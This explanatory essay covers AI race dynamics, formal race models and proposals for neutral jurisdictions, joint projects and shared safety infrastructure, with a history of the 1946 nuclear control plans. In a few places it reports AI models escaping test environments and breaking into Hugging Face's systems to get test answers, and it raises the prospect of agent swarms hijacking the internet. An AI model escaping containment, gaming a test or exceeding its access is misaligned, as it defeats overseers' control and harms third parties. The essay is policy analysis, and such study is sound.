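# Neutral jurisdictions and shared AI infrastructure as ways to slow an AI race

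## Why AI developers race and what sharing is meant to change

A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. These companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and the US and Chinese governments treat their success as a matter of national strength. Building a frontier system takes a lot of compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Testing the finished system for safety also takes time. Testers need to learn, for instance, whether it will help a stranger break into a hospital's computers, or whether it ignores its operators' instructions when it works alone.

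AI developers are racing, in the sense used here, when they give up some safety work for speed because each expects to lose if it is slower. A company that thinks a test is worth a month's delay but skips it because of a competitor is racing, while one that skips it because its engineers think it worthless is not. Since the problem lies in the relationship between rivals, one family of proposals tries to improve that relationship by having them share a laboratory, a data centre, safety tools, or a site in a third country.

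### A month of testing

Suppose a company finishes a new model on 1 March. Its safety team has seen the model escape its closed test environment and wants four weeks to find out why. A competitor has a similar model nearly ready. If both companies spend the month testing, they reach the market in the same order, with safer products. If only the first one waits, the competitor signs up the big customers in March and starts using its model to design the next one. The first company's managers conclude that they should release now, whatever the competitor does. The competitor's managers reason the same way, so both companies release models they would rather have tested first.

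Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to both AI companies and countries. The name fits only under certain conditions. If the company knows that its competitor is three months behind, it gives up almost nothing by taking the month for testing. If a disastrous release would ruin the company, testing is the better choice even against a close competitor. The strength of the pressure to race depends on what the company stands to gain by being first, what it fears its competitor would do with a lead, and how much it knows about the competitor's progress.

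AI developers race partly for money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in the prospectus for its November 2026 share listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Developers also have a reason to race that most markets lack, because they now use each model to help build its successor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that holds across the industry, a company one month ahead in March could be further ahead by summer, and spending a month on testing would set a company back by more than a month.

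A company that cares little for the money might still hurry because it fears what a rival would do with the lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, counts excessive power in the hands of one person or company as one of the two major risks of AI. The fear is stronger between states. Anthropic argued in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and authoritarian regimes must not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as one reason against stopping development. A developer with this motive won't slow down in return for a share of the profits.

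Fear among developers also creates more fear. Amodei hopes that a careful company can lead others to adopt good practices, but concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi goes further in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to set a good example, and so induces others to race there too.

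Not knowing where competitors stand strengthens both motives. A company that knows it leads by six weeks can spend four weeks testing and still come first. If it knows only that its lead is somewhere between zero and three months, it could lose first place by testing for that long. It also cannot see whether a competitor that promised to test is doing so. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI argued in November that without shared standards, a lab that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are slowing down too.

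Even companies willing to share information would struggle to compare their progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one common metric. But according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), each lab uses different data, and gains made after the first stage of training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Sharing could also speed up the race, because a company that thought it had a comfortable lead would have a new reason to skip the month if it learned that its competitor was three days behind. Researchers have studied this possibility in detail using formal models of races.

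### The pauses and the calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did so to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, according to its November statement, covered in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026). That September it also dropped plans to release GPT-6 Astra's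 successor, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Exame.

So a company can slow down alone, at least temporarily and after a scare. That counts against the bleakest reading of the prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody ever waits. But the companies' statements about the competitive disadvantage of waiting fit the dilemma better. OpenAI cited the disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without losing ground. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

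These estimates come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to make their sacrifices look large. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the dates of the company's more recent training delay, and that its products kept shipping during the delay. The line in the prospectus is better evidence of pressure than any essay, because a false statement there carries legal risk.

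On 28 July employees of rival companies published a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did the chief scientist of Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

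The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from stepping back by itself. Experts whom Nolan consulted said no company can *credibly* slow down alone, so the labs want a neutral party, with government backing, to confirm that everybody has slowed. This is a request for verification, which means checking that a party does what it agreed to do rather than taking its word for it.

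In September, Amodei (2026) made his own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that borrowed the letter's slogan. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI now helps to build AI. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier (The Indian Express,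 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

President Trump responded coolly to Amodei's essay. He said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report that Kumari quotes. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly, in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That suspicion has some basis, because Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and expects them to widen the American lead over three to five years.

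By the end of November both companies had gone further in their published statements. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may outstrip people but named no one to check compliance. Amodei asked for a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own. Comparing the two figures gives a rough idea of how much caution a company thinks it can exercise alone, although Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment and may lengthen it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks the companies should stop altogether, could hardly find words for how little 14 days would achieve.

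### Companies and states

A known remedy for a race between companies in one country is a law that binds them all. The waiting period Amodei wants would be such a law. He notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

No government has the authority to enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so any agreement has to survive each side's temptation to break it, openly or in secret, for an advantage. In Kumari's summary, Amodei would accept only agreements with strong verification, or ones so limited that breaking them would not give the violator an existential military advantage. He regards a broad limit on the speed of AI development as much harder, because the incentive to break it could be enormous.

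The race between states also shapes the race between companies. Amodei argues that American developers can slow down together only as far as their lead over China allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pass them. Kumari cites reporting that American companies are months ahead and that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's compute, but also that Chinese companies get more out of fewer chips. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger, and the danger more manageable, than Amodei does. Both want a slowdown, but they disagree about how far the United States can slow down without losing its lead, partly because neither can see inside the Chinese laboratories, which a domestic law would not change.

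### Four things rivals could share

In a joint project, several states or companies own one organisation that itself builds advanced AI. The main aim is to share the prize for finishing first. If Washington and Beijing each owned half of the winning laboratory, neither would gain by rushing it, and a month of testing would delay both equally. Each would also have staff inside the laboratory, so both would know more about its progress and have less to fear. This fails if a partner keeps a better laboratory at home. It also fails if the most important rival stays outside, because a project among allies may only give that rival a larger competitor to chase. A merger gives up any benefits of competition, which OpenAI credits with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

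A mutually trusted data centre leaves each side to develop AI on its own. Both rivals inspect and accept the centre's hardware and the way it runs, and they use it to check claims about AI work elsewhere. If one side declares that it trained a model within an agreed limit, the centre's machines might repeat a sample of the training to see whether the results match. This reduces uncertainty, mainly about whether the other side is keeping its word. Winning the race remains as valuable as before, so the rivals still need an agreement worth checking. They also cannot use the centre to check work that a party never declares.

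Rivals could also put much of their compute in data centres in third countries, preferably in a neutral jurisdiction, a country or zone outside both rivals' control. This would discourage cheating mainly through fear of losing the chips. They can serve as a hostage, an asset that a party puts within its rival's reach and would lose if it broke a promise. If one side cheated, the host state could cut the power, leaving the cheat with only the chips it had at home. That would lengthen its breakout time, the time a defecting party needs to reach a decisive capability. How much this reassures each side depends on the share of compute that stays at home and on whether the host can resist pressure from an angry great power. The arrangement is less useful between companies under one government, since that government can already shut down a data centre on its own soil.

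Shared safety infrastructure consists of facilities, tools or channels that rivals use together to test, monitor or contain AI while each goes on building its own. Examples include a hotline for reporting accidents, which would reduce ignorance, and a common method for keeping a model inside its test environment. If the containment method cut the month of testing to a week, the company in the example would lose less by testing, whatever its reason for hurrying. Companies and states can both start with this kind of sharing because neither has to hand over its models or reveal how far it has got. For the same reason, the prize and the fear that drive the race remain, and a company could use the three weeks it saved to go faster.

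## What race models predict when rivals share

Sharing safety tools could make rival AI developers more careful, or it could just speed them up. Learning of a rival's progress could either reassure a developer or alarm it. Several researchers have built mathematical models to work out which effect is larger in each case, and many of these models build on the same eight-page report.

### Capability, safety and enmity

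In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

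The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference because only the winner turns on its AI. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling μ sets how much skill counts. When μ is high, the teams differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes the result, but when it is low, the most reckless team usually wins.

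Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for three states of knowledge.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team also takes on extra risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and expected loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

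If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again with 1 as the maximum, so weaker teams take more risk. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to that gap divided by e, the highest level that doesn't let the runner-up overtake it.

### Two teams, then a merger

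In an example with two teams, μ is 1.5, enmity is 1, and Team A has a capability of 1.2 to Team B's 0.9. A wins whatever the teams know about these capabilities, but the risk of disaster rises as they know more. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25 per cent. If each knows only its own, A chooses 0.6 and the risk is 40 per cent. If each also knows the other's, B drops all its precautions and scores 0.9. A can match that score only by cutting its safety to 0.3, which raises the risk to 70 per cent.

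If B's capability is only 0.2, A still chooses a safety level of 0.6 when it knows only its own capability, because it can't see how weak B is. When both capabilities are public, A sees a gap of 1 and takes every precaution, so the risk falls from 40 per cent to zero. Disclosure therefore lowers the risk in a lopsided race, though it raises the risk in a close one.

The table averages over all possible capabilities, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ at 1.5.

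| Risk of disaster | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 44% | 40% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk in every column. It also makes full disclosure slightly safer than partial secrecy, when it had been slightly more dangerous. A merger that turns three bitter rivals into two lowers the risk from 63 per cent to about 50 per cent when teams know their own strength. If the last two teams also merge, the formulas no longer apply, but the remaining team has no rival to outrun and gains nothing by lowering its safety, so it chooses a safety level of 1. This is the best theoretical argument for a joint project, and it depends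 on every capable team joining.

A partial merger can raise the risk. Suppose two of three mildly hostile rivals merge, and the third becomes strongly hostile because it now faces a much larger competitor. That moves the race from the fourth row of the table to the first, and the risk rises in all three columns. Armstrong and colleagues also found a case in which adding teams lowers the risk. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

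### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this rule for a race between two states. In its model, a better score only improves a state's chances of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness, m. A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 95 per cent when m is 10.

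Greater decisiveness (m) usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the race is safer when both states' capabilities are public if m is below about 6. Above that, it is safer when each state knows only its own capability. When luck matters a lot, two states that learn they are level have little reason to cut corners, while a state that knows only that it is weak may still do so.

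Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to discourage the Americans. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented much of that rush. But when the launch of the Sputnik satellite publicly revealed that the Americans were narrowly behind, they sped up. These examples show how the mechanism could work but don't test it, because the paper offers only one for each combination of secrecy and distance, and the American missile programme could have other explanations.

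Nobody knows the value of m for AI. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, which would suggest that luck still decides the race. That is less reassuring now that developers use each model to help build the next one, because a small lead may grow. Disclosing each side's exact progress could therefore do harm.

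But the models consider only disclosure of capability, while inspectors who check an agreed safety level reveal whether teams are taking precautions. Suppose Teams A and B, with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, could both commit to complete safety and check that the other had done so. A would still win, and the risk would be zero. Ideally, an arrangement between close rivals would let each see whether the other is taking its precautions while revealing as little as possible about either team's progress.

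Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked at races in which the loser can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before anyone had won the race. In such races, each side benefits less from its own caution because its rival may cause the disaster anyway, so both spend less on safety. A shared test site could reduce this danger if it prevented accidents by whoever was behind.

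### Safer technology and bolder rivals

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found conditions under which sharing safety tools makes a race more dangerous, although such tools look like the least controversial thing to share. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race does.

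In one numerical example, the rivals are fairly friendly, with enmity at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states hold back, but they both deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage.

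Suppose researchers make this version safer, cutting its risk from 25 to 15 per cent. With the paper's other values, the risk that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 16. Each use is safer, but the states now use a version that they would otherwise have left alone. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver takes bends faster because the car has better brakes.

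Once both states are deploying the most powerful version anyway, making it safer is a gain. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they will accept more danger to avoid losing. So sharing a partial safety fix is more likely to help bitter rivals than friendly states. Stafford and colleagues suggest waiting to share some results until they reduce the danger substantially, or working on the safety of less powerful versions so that states choose those instead.

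This is a concern for anyone who plans to share a containment method between AI companies. A method that catches half of all escapes might be just good enough to persuade a cautious company to run a model it had kept switched off. The effect is weaker when companies are already running their most capable models, as they mostly are. The calculation also uses the safest of the possible equilibria. Real rivals could be taking more risks to begin with, in which case a safety fix would do more good.

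In the same model, close races are not always the most dangerous. When enmity is high, a laggard with a technology that might just work gambles on it immediately. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it has less reason to gamble. A third country might conclude that it should help the laggard catch up or help the leader pull away. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying that conclusion too broadly and think reducing enmity may work better.

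### Pooling research can speed it up

The standard economic model of shared research between companies comes from Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin, who in 1988 analysed two firms that sell the same product and do research to lower their costs. Some of each firm's findings leak to the other. The firms can set their research budgets separately or together, but they compete for customers either way.

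If less than half the benefit of a finding leaks to the rival, firms that set research budgets together do less research than firms that set them separately. Firms do research largely to take customers from rivals, and partners who maximise their joint profit have no reason to do that. If more than half leaks, partners do more research, because separate firms hold back when a rival would benefit without doing the work.

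In an example with invented values, two rivals with perfect secrecy each do 1.25 units of research. If they agree on budgets but keep their results secret, each does 0.59. If they agree on budgets and also pool all their results, each does 1.43 and also benefits from the other's 1.43. A joint AI laboratory that pooled everything could move faster than either rival alone, while a budget agreement between laboratories that keep their results secret would slow both down. The extra effort from pooling is welcome for safety research, which benefits everyone and leaks easily. However, the firms in this model fear only lost sales, so it is weak evidence about states that fear each other.

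### What keeps a partner in

A joint project lasts only while each side prefers it to leaving. As an illustration with invented numbers, let two sides divide a prize worth 1 if the project succeeds safely. Disaster is worth nothing, and so is losing a race. The joint project avoids disaster with probability C, and a race avoids it with probability R. A side with share *a* of the prize, which would win a race with probability w, stays in as long as

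a × C > w × R.

Let C be 0.95 and R be 0.6. The leader would win a race 70 per cent of the time, so leaving is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to it, and it stays if its share is above 0.42 / 0.95, or 44 per cent. The laggard would win 30 per cent of the time, so it stays if its share is above 19 per cent. An equal split therefore keeps both in.

If both sides think a race would be fairly safe, with R at 0.9, the leader wants at least 66 per cent and the laggard at least 28 per cent. A deal is still possible, but an equal split no longer is, and only 6 per cent is left to bargain over. Partners who disagree about the danger of AI may find that no split satisfies them both, even if they agree about everything else.

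Secret defection is harder to deal with. In an open race the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, so some split always works as long as cooperation is safer than racing. But a side that defects secretly gets a head start while its partner keeps the agreement. If that would give either side a 90 per cent chance of winning, each needs 57 per cent of the prize to stay in the agreement, and together those shares exceed the whole prize. Early detection or a long breakout time shortens the head start and makes a deal possible again.

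The calculation assumes that the sides can divide the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that bargaining over shares makes sense when a technology could suddenly shift power from one state to another. Two states can't easily split a military advantage over each other the way two companies can split profits and sue over the accounts.

### Promises when power is shifting

Even a fair split can fail if one side is growing stronger. Suppose that after a year the leader in the first example has learned enough to win a race 90 per cent of the time. Leaving is then worth 0.54 to it, more than the 0.475 it would get from half of the joint project. It leaves or demands a larger share, and a laggard that expects this may never join.

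The political scientist James Fearon made the general argument in 1995 to explain why states fight wars that both sides know are wasteful. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. Its declining rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still can. Robert Powell later showed that such deals break down when power shifts so far and so fast that no concession the rising state can make now would offset what it could take later. An AI system that helps to build its successor could cause a shift that large and fast.

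Paying the laggard to stay out of the race does not solve this. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that a leader has no reason to keep paying once the laggard is too far behind to race. The laggard knows this, so it turns the deal down. If the leader pays everything upfront, the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

One proposal is for the leader to share some of its technology if the laggard gives up research on the most dangerous kind. Each transfer keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the transfers stop, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. The two sides also avoid duplicating research, and the laggard receives methods that the leader has already tested. The proposal is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and received help with civilian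 nuclear power.

Whether rivals accept the deal depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, where the stakes are high, a laggard one step behind refuses because it might still win. At two steps both sides accept, and at three or more the leader refuses because it expects to win without sharing anything. Stafford and Trager find that such pacts can survive imperfect monitoring, though the leader still has to judge what is safe to share. This is harder with AI than with civilian reactors, which are very different from warheads, because a general-purpose model that writes good software may also be good at attacking it. Hostages can also help hold a state to an agreement, because it would still stand to lose them after it had become stronger.

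### War, theft and deception

None of these models lets a loser bomb the winner's data centres; the worst it can do is gamble on its own technology. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the possibility of an attack matters a great deal. They start from two assumptions shared by advocates of an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want to survive. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before completion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A system strong enough to defeat a great power's army would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control, and its owner's democracy even if it did not.

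Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other won't. If sharing made verification reliable, that would be enough to end a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would also need a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating.

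The argument works well against people who accept both assumptions, but less well against a government that expects AI to bring steady economic and military gains, with no single moment of victory. Such a government could keep racing one step at a time without ever believing it was risking its survival.

Visibility can also have a different effect when rivals can sabotage each other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which states keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher think this arrangement can be stable only if each side can see a good deal of what the other is doing. So the capability information that causes a sprint in the model of Armstrong and colleagues might prevent one under these threats, although it would also show a nervous rival what to sabotage.

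Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the competing views into one model of two states, each of which either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The cost of catastrophe can be many times larger than the value of winning, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues does not allow. Four outcomes follow, depending mainly on that cost and on the gap between the states:

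- If both think the cost is low enough, both race, especially when they are nearly level.
- If both think it is extremely high, both pause, whatever the other does.
- In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear being the only one to stop, as in the trust dilemma.
- If the leader fears catastrophe and the laggard sees a chance to overtake, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

Verification fits the third case. In the fourth, a frightened leader has to give the laggard a reason to stop, such as, perhaps, a technology-sharing pact. In the first, verification alone changes nothing because neither side wants to stop.

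Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing open letters and opinion polls. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Public polls are also weak evidence of what leaders believe. President Trump's response to Amodei's essay puts him nearer to the first case than the third.

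Role-playing games give some idea of what people do when they can make moves that the equations leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. Companies usually started racing, and they often told governments that safety came first while neglecting it internally. They tended to split into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Players stole each other's AI models or research secrets in nearly every game, so capabilities rarely stayed as private as the race models allow. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, which fits poorly with race models that have a single winner.

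Good endings almost always required coordination, but cooperation generally came about only when governments imposed it. Players commonly deceived each other even after signing agreements to slow down.

The findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators of a game designed partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and players lose nothing real when they start a war. The findings are therefore better evidence of what formal models overlook than of what the US or Chinese government would do. The facilitators came to think that an agreement often has to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. This fits the models well, because such a guarantee would make losing less frightening, and in every race model described here lower enmity either reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged.

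## Internationally owned nuclear plants: the 1946 plan and the fuel consortia

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government did not expect to keep that monopoly. The State Department asked five consultants how the world might avoid an atomic arms race. They proposed an international authority that would own every uranium mine and every plant that could make bomb material, including the American ones.

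David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group. It worked for a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, so its report became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. According to the online history *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did the most to shape it.

### Why inspection would not be enough

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously gave up the obvious solution they had started from, which was to ban bombs, let each country develop nuclear power for itself and send inspectors to check.

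The main difficulty for the 1946 plan was that nuclear power and nuclear weapons need much of the same equipment. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, and a reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium, the other bomb material. Inspectors could examine every machine and still not know what the owner meant to do with the product.

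Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that one enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. They would have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too. Few good engineers would want a job looking for other people's bad faith. Those who took it would fall behind the science, and they couldn't look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

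The most important objection was that a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, even if both had signed the ban sincerely. The consultants thought this suspicion would overwhelm any inspectorate as long as countries ran the dangerous plants themselves. They still wanted inspectors, but they wanted to make the inspectors' job much easier.

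### What the authority would own

Control could start with uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can help to make bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that rich deposits of both occurred only under special conditions, so an authority that controlled the ore would control the first step towards every bomb.

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and building the weapon. The authority would therefore have a monopoly on uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research into atomic explosives. Countries and companies could use radioactive materials in medicine and science, run small research reactors and, under licence, build power stations.

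The power stations would run on "denatured" fuel leased from the authority. Denaturing meant mixing in other forms of uranium or plutonium that made the fuel hard to use in a bomb. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Denaturing was one of the weaker parts of the plan. The consultants warned that new methods might overcome it, and in 1962 the United States tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the form they had hoped would make plutonium hard to use in weapons.

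Because the line between safe and dangerous activities would move, the authority had to be a leading research organisation. Its engineers would visit national laboratories to give advice and would see what was going on there.

### How a seizure would serve as a warning

International ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what its owner planned to do with the ore. A secret bomb programme would also need refineries, enrichment plants or reactors, and weapons workshops, and Barnard and colleagues thought nobody could hide an effort that large.

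A government could still send soldiers into the authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants conceded that any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that no host had much more than its rivals. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once that it was preparing for war. It would not gain much of a lead, because they would have similar plants within their own borders.

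This protection had a drawback. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the United Nations that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but that one which seized an international plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would therefore have shortened the host's breakout time in return for an unmistakable warning. That exchange is worthwhile only if the other countries are ready to agree on a response and act within the year. The plan also offered less to countries with no plants of their own, which would have had to rely on the great powers to respond.

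### What Baruch changed and what Moscow proposed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority, the spreading of plants and the idea that any unlicensed operation was a warning, but he let the authority manage some dangerous plants without owning them. He also added punishments for violators, which permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate because a bomb could follow a seizure in perhaps 12 months.

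Delegates applauded the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. Their objection was reasonable, because punishing the Soviet Union or the United States for seizing a plant would probably have meant war, with or without a lawful vote. The consultants' scheme depended less on the Security Council, because a seizure would warn other countries, which could then respond alone or together.

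Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. In July he added that countries should punish violators within their own borders, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

| | The consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June–July 1946 |
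|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | An international authority, as owner | An international authority, as owner or manager | Each country |
| Who responds to violations | Other countries, alone or together | The treaty's members, with no veto | Each country at home; the veto stays |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months of ratification |

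The last row contains the hardest disagreement, since each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would let foreign geologists survey its territory and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own. The consultants' plan had not solved this problem either, and Acheson's committee stressed that it did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset.

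On 30 December the commission approved the main principles of the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union abstaining, according to a US government chronology published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The consultants had expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after they wrote.

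### Why the talks failed

One explanation for the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan is that Baruch added a clause Moscow was bound to refuse. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (Nuremberg.media, 2021), a Russian account, puts more weight on who would have run the proposed authority, which would have decided by majority vote outside the Security Council. The United States could count on the majority. Western governments blamed the Soviet plan. In a later General Assembly debate, recorded by the United Nations, a speaker dismissed that plan as a ban with no effective means of enforcement.

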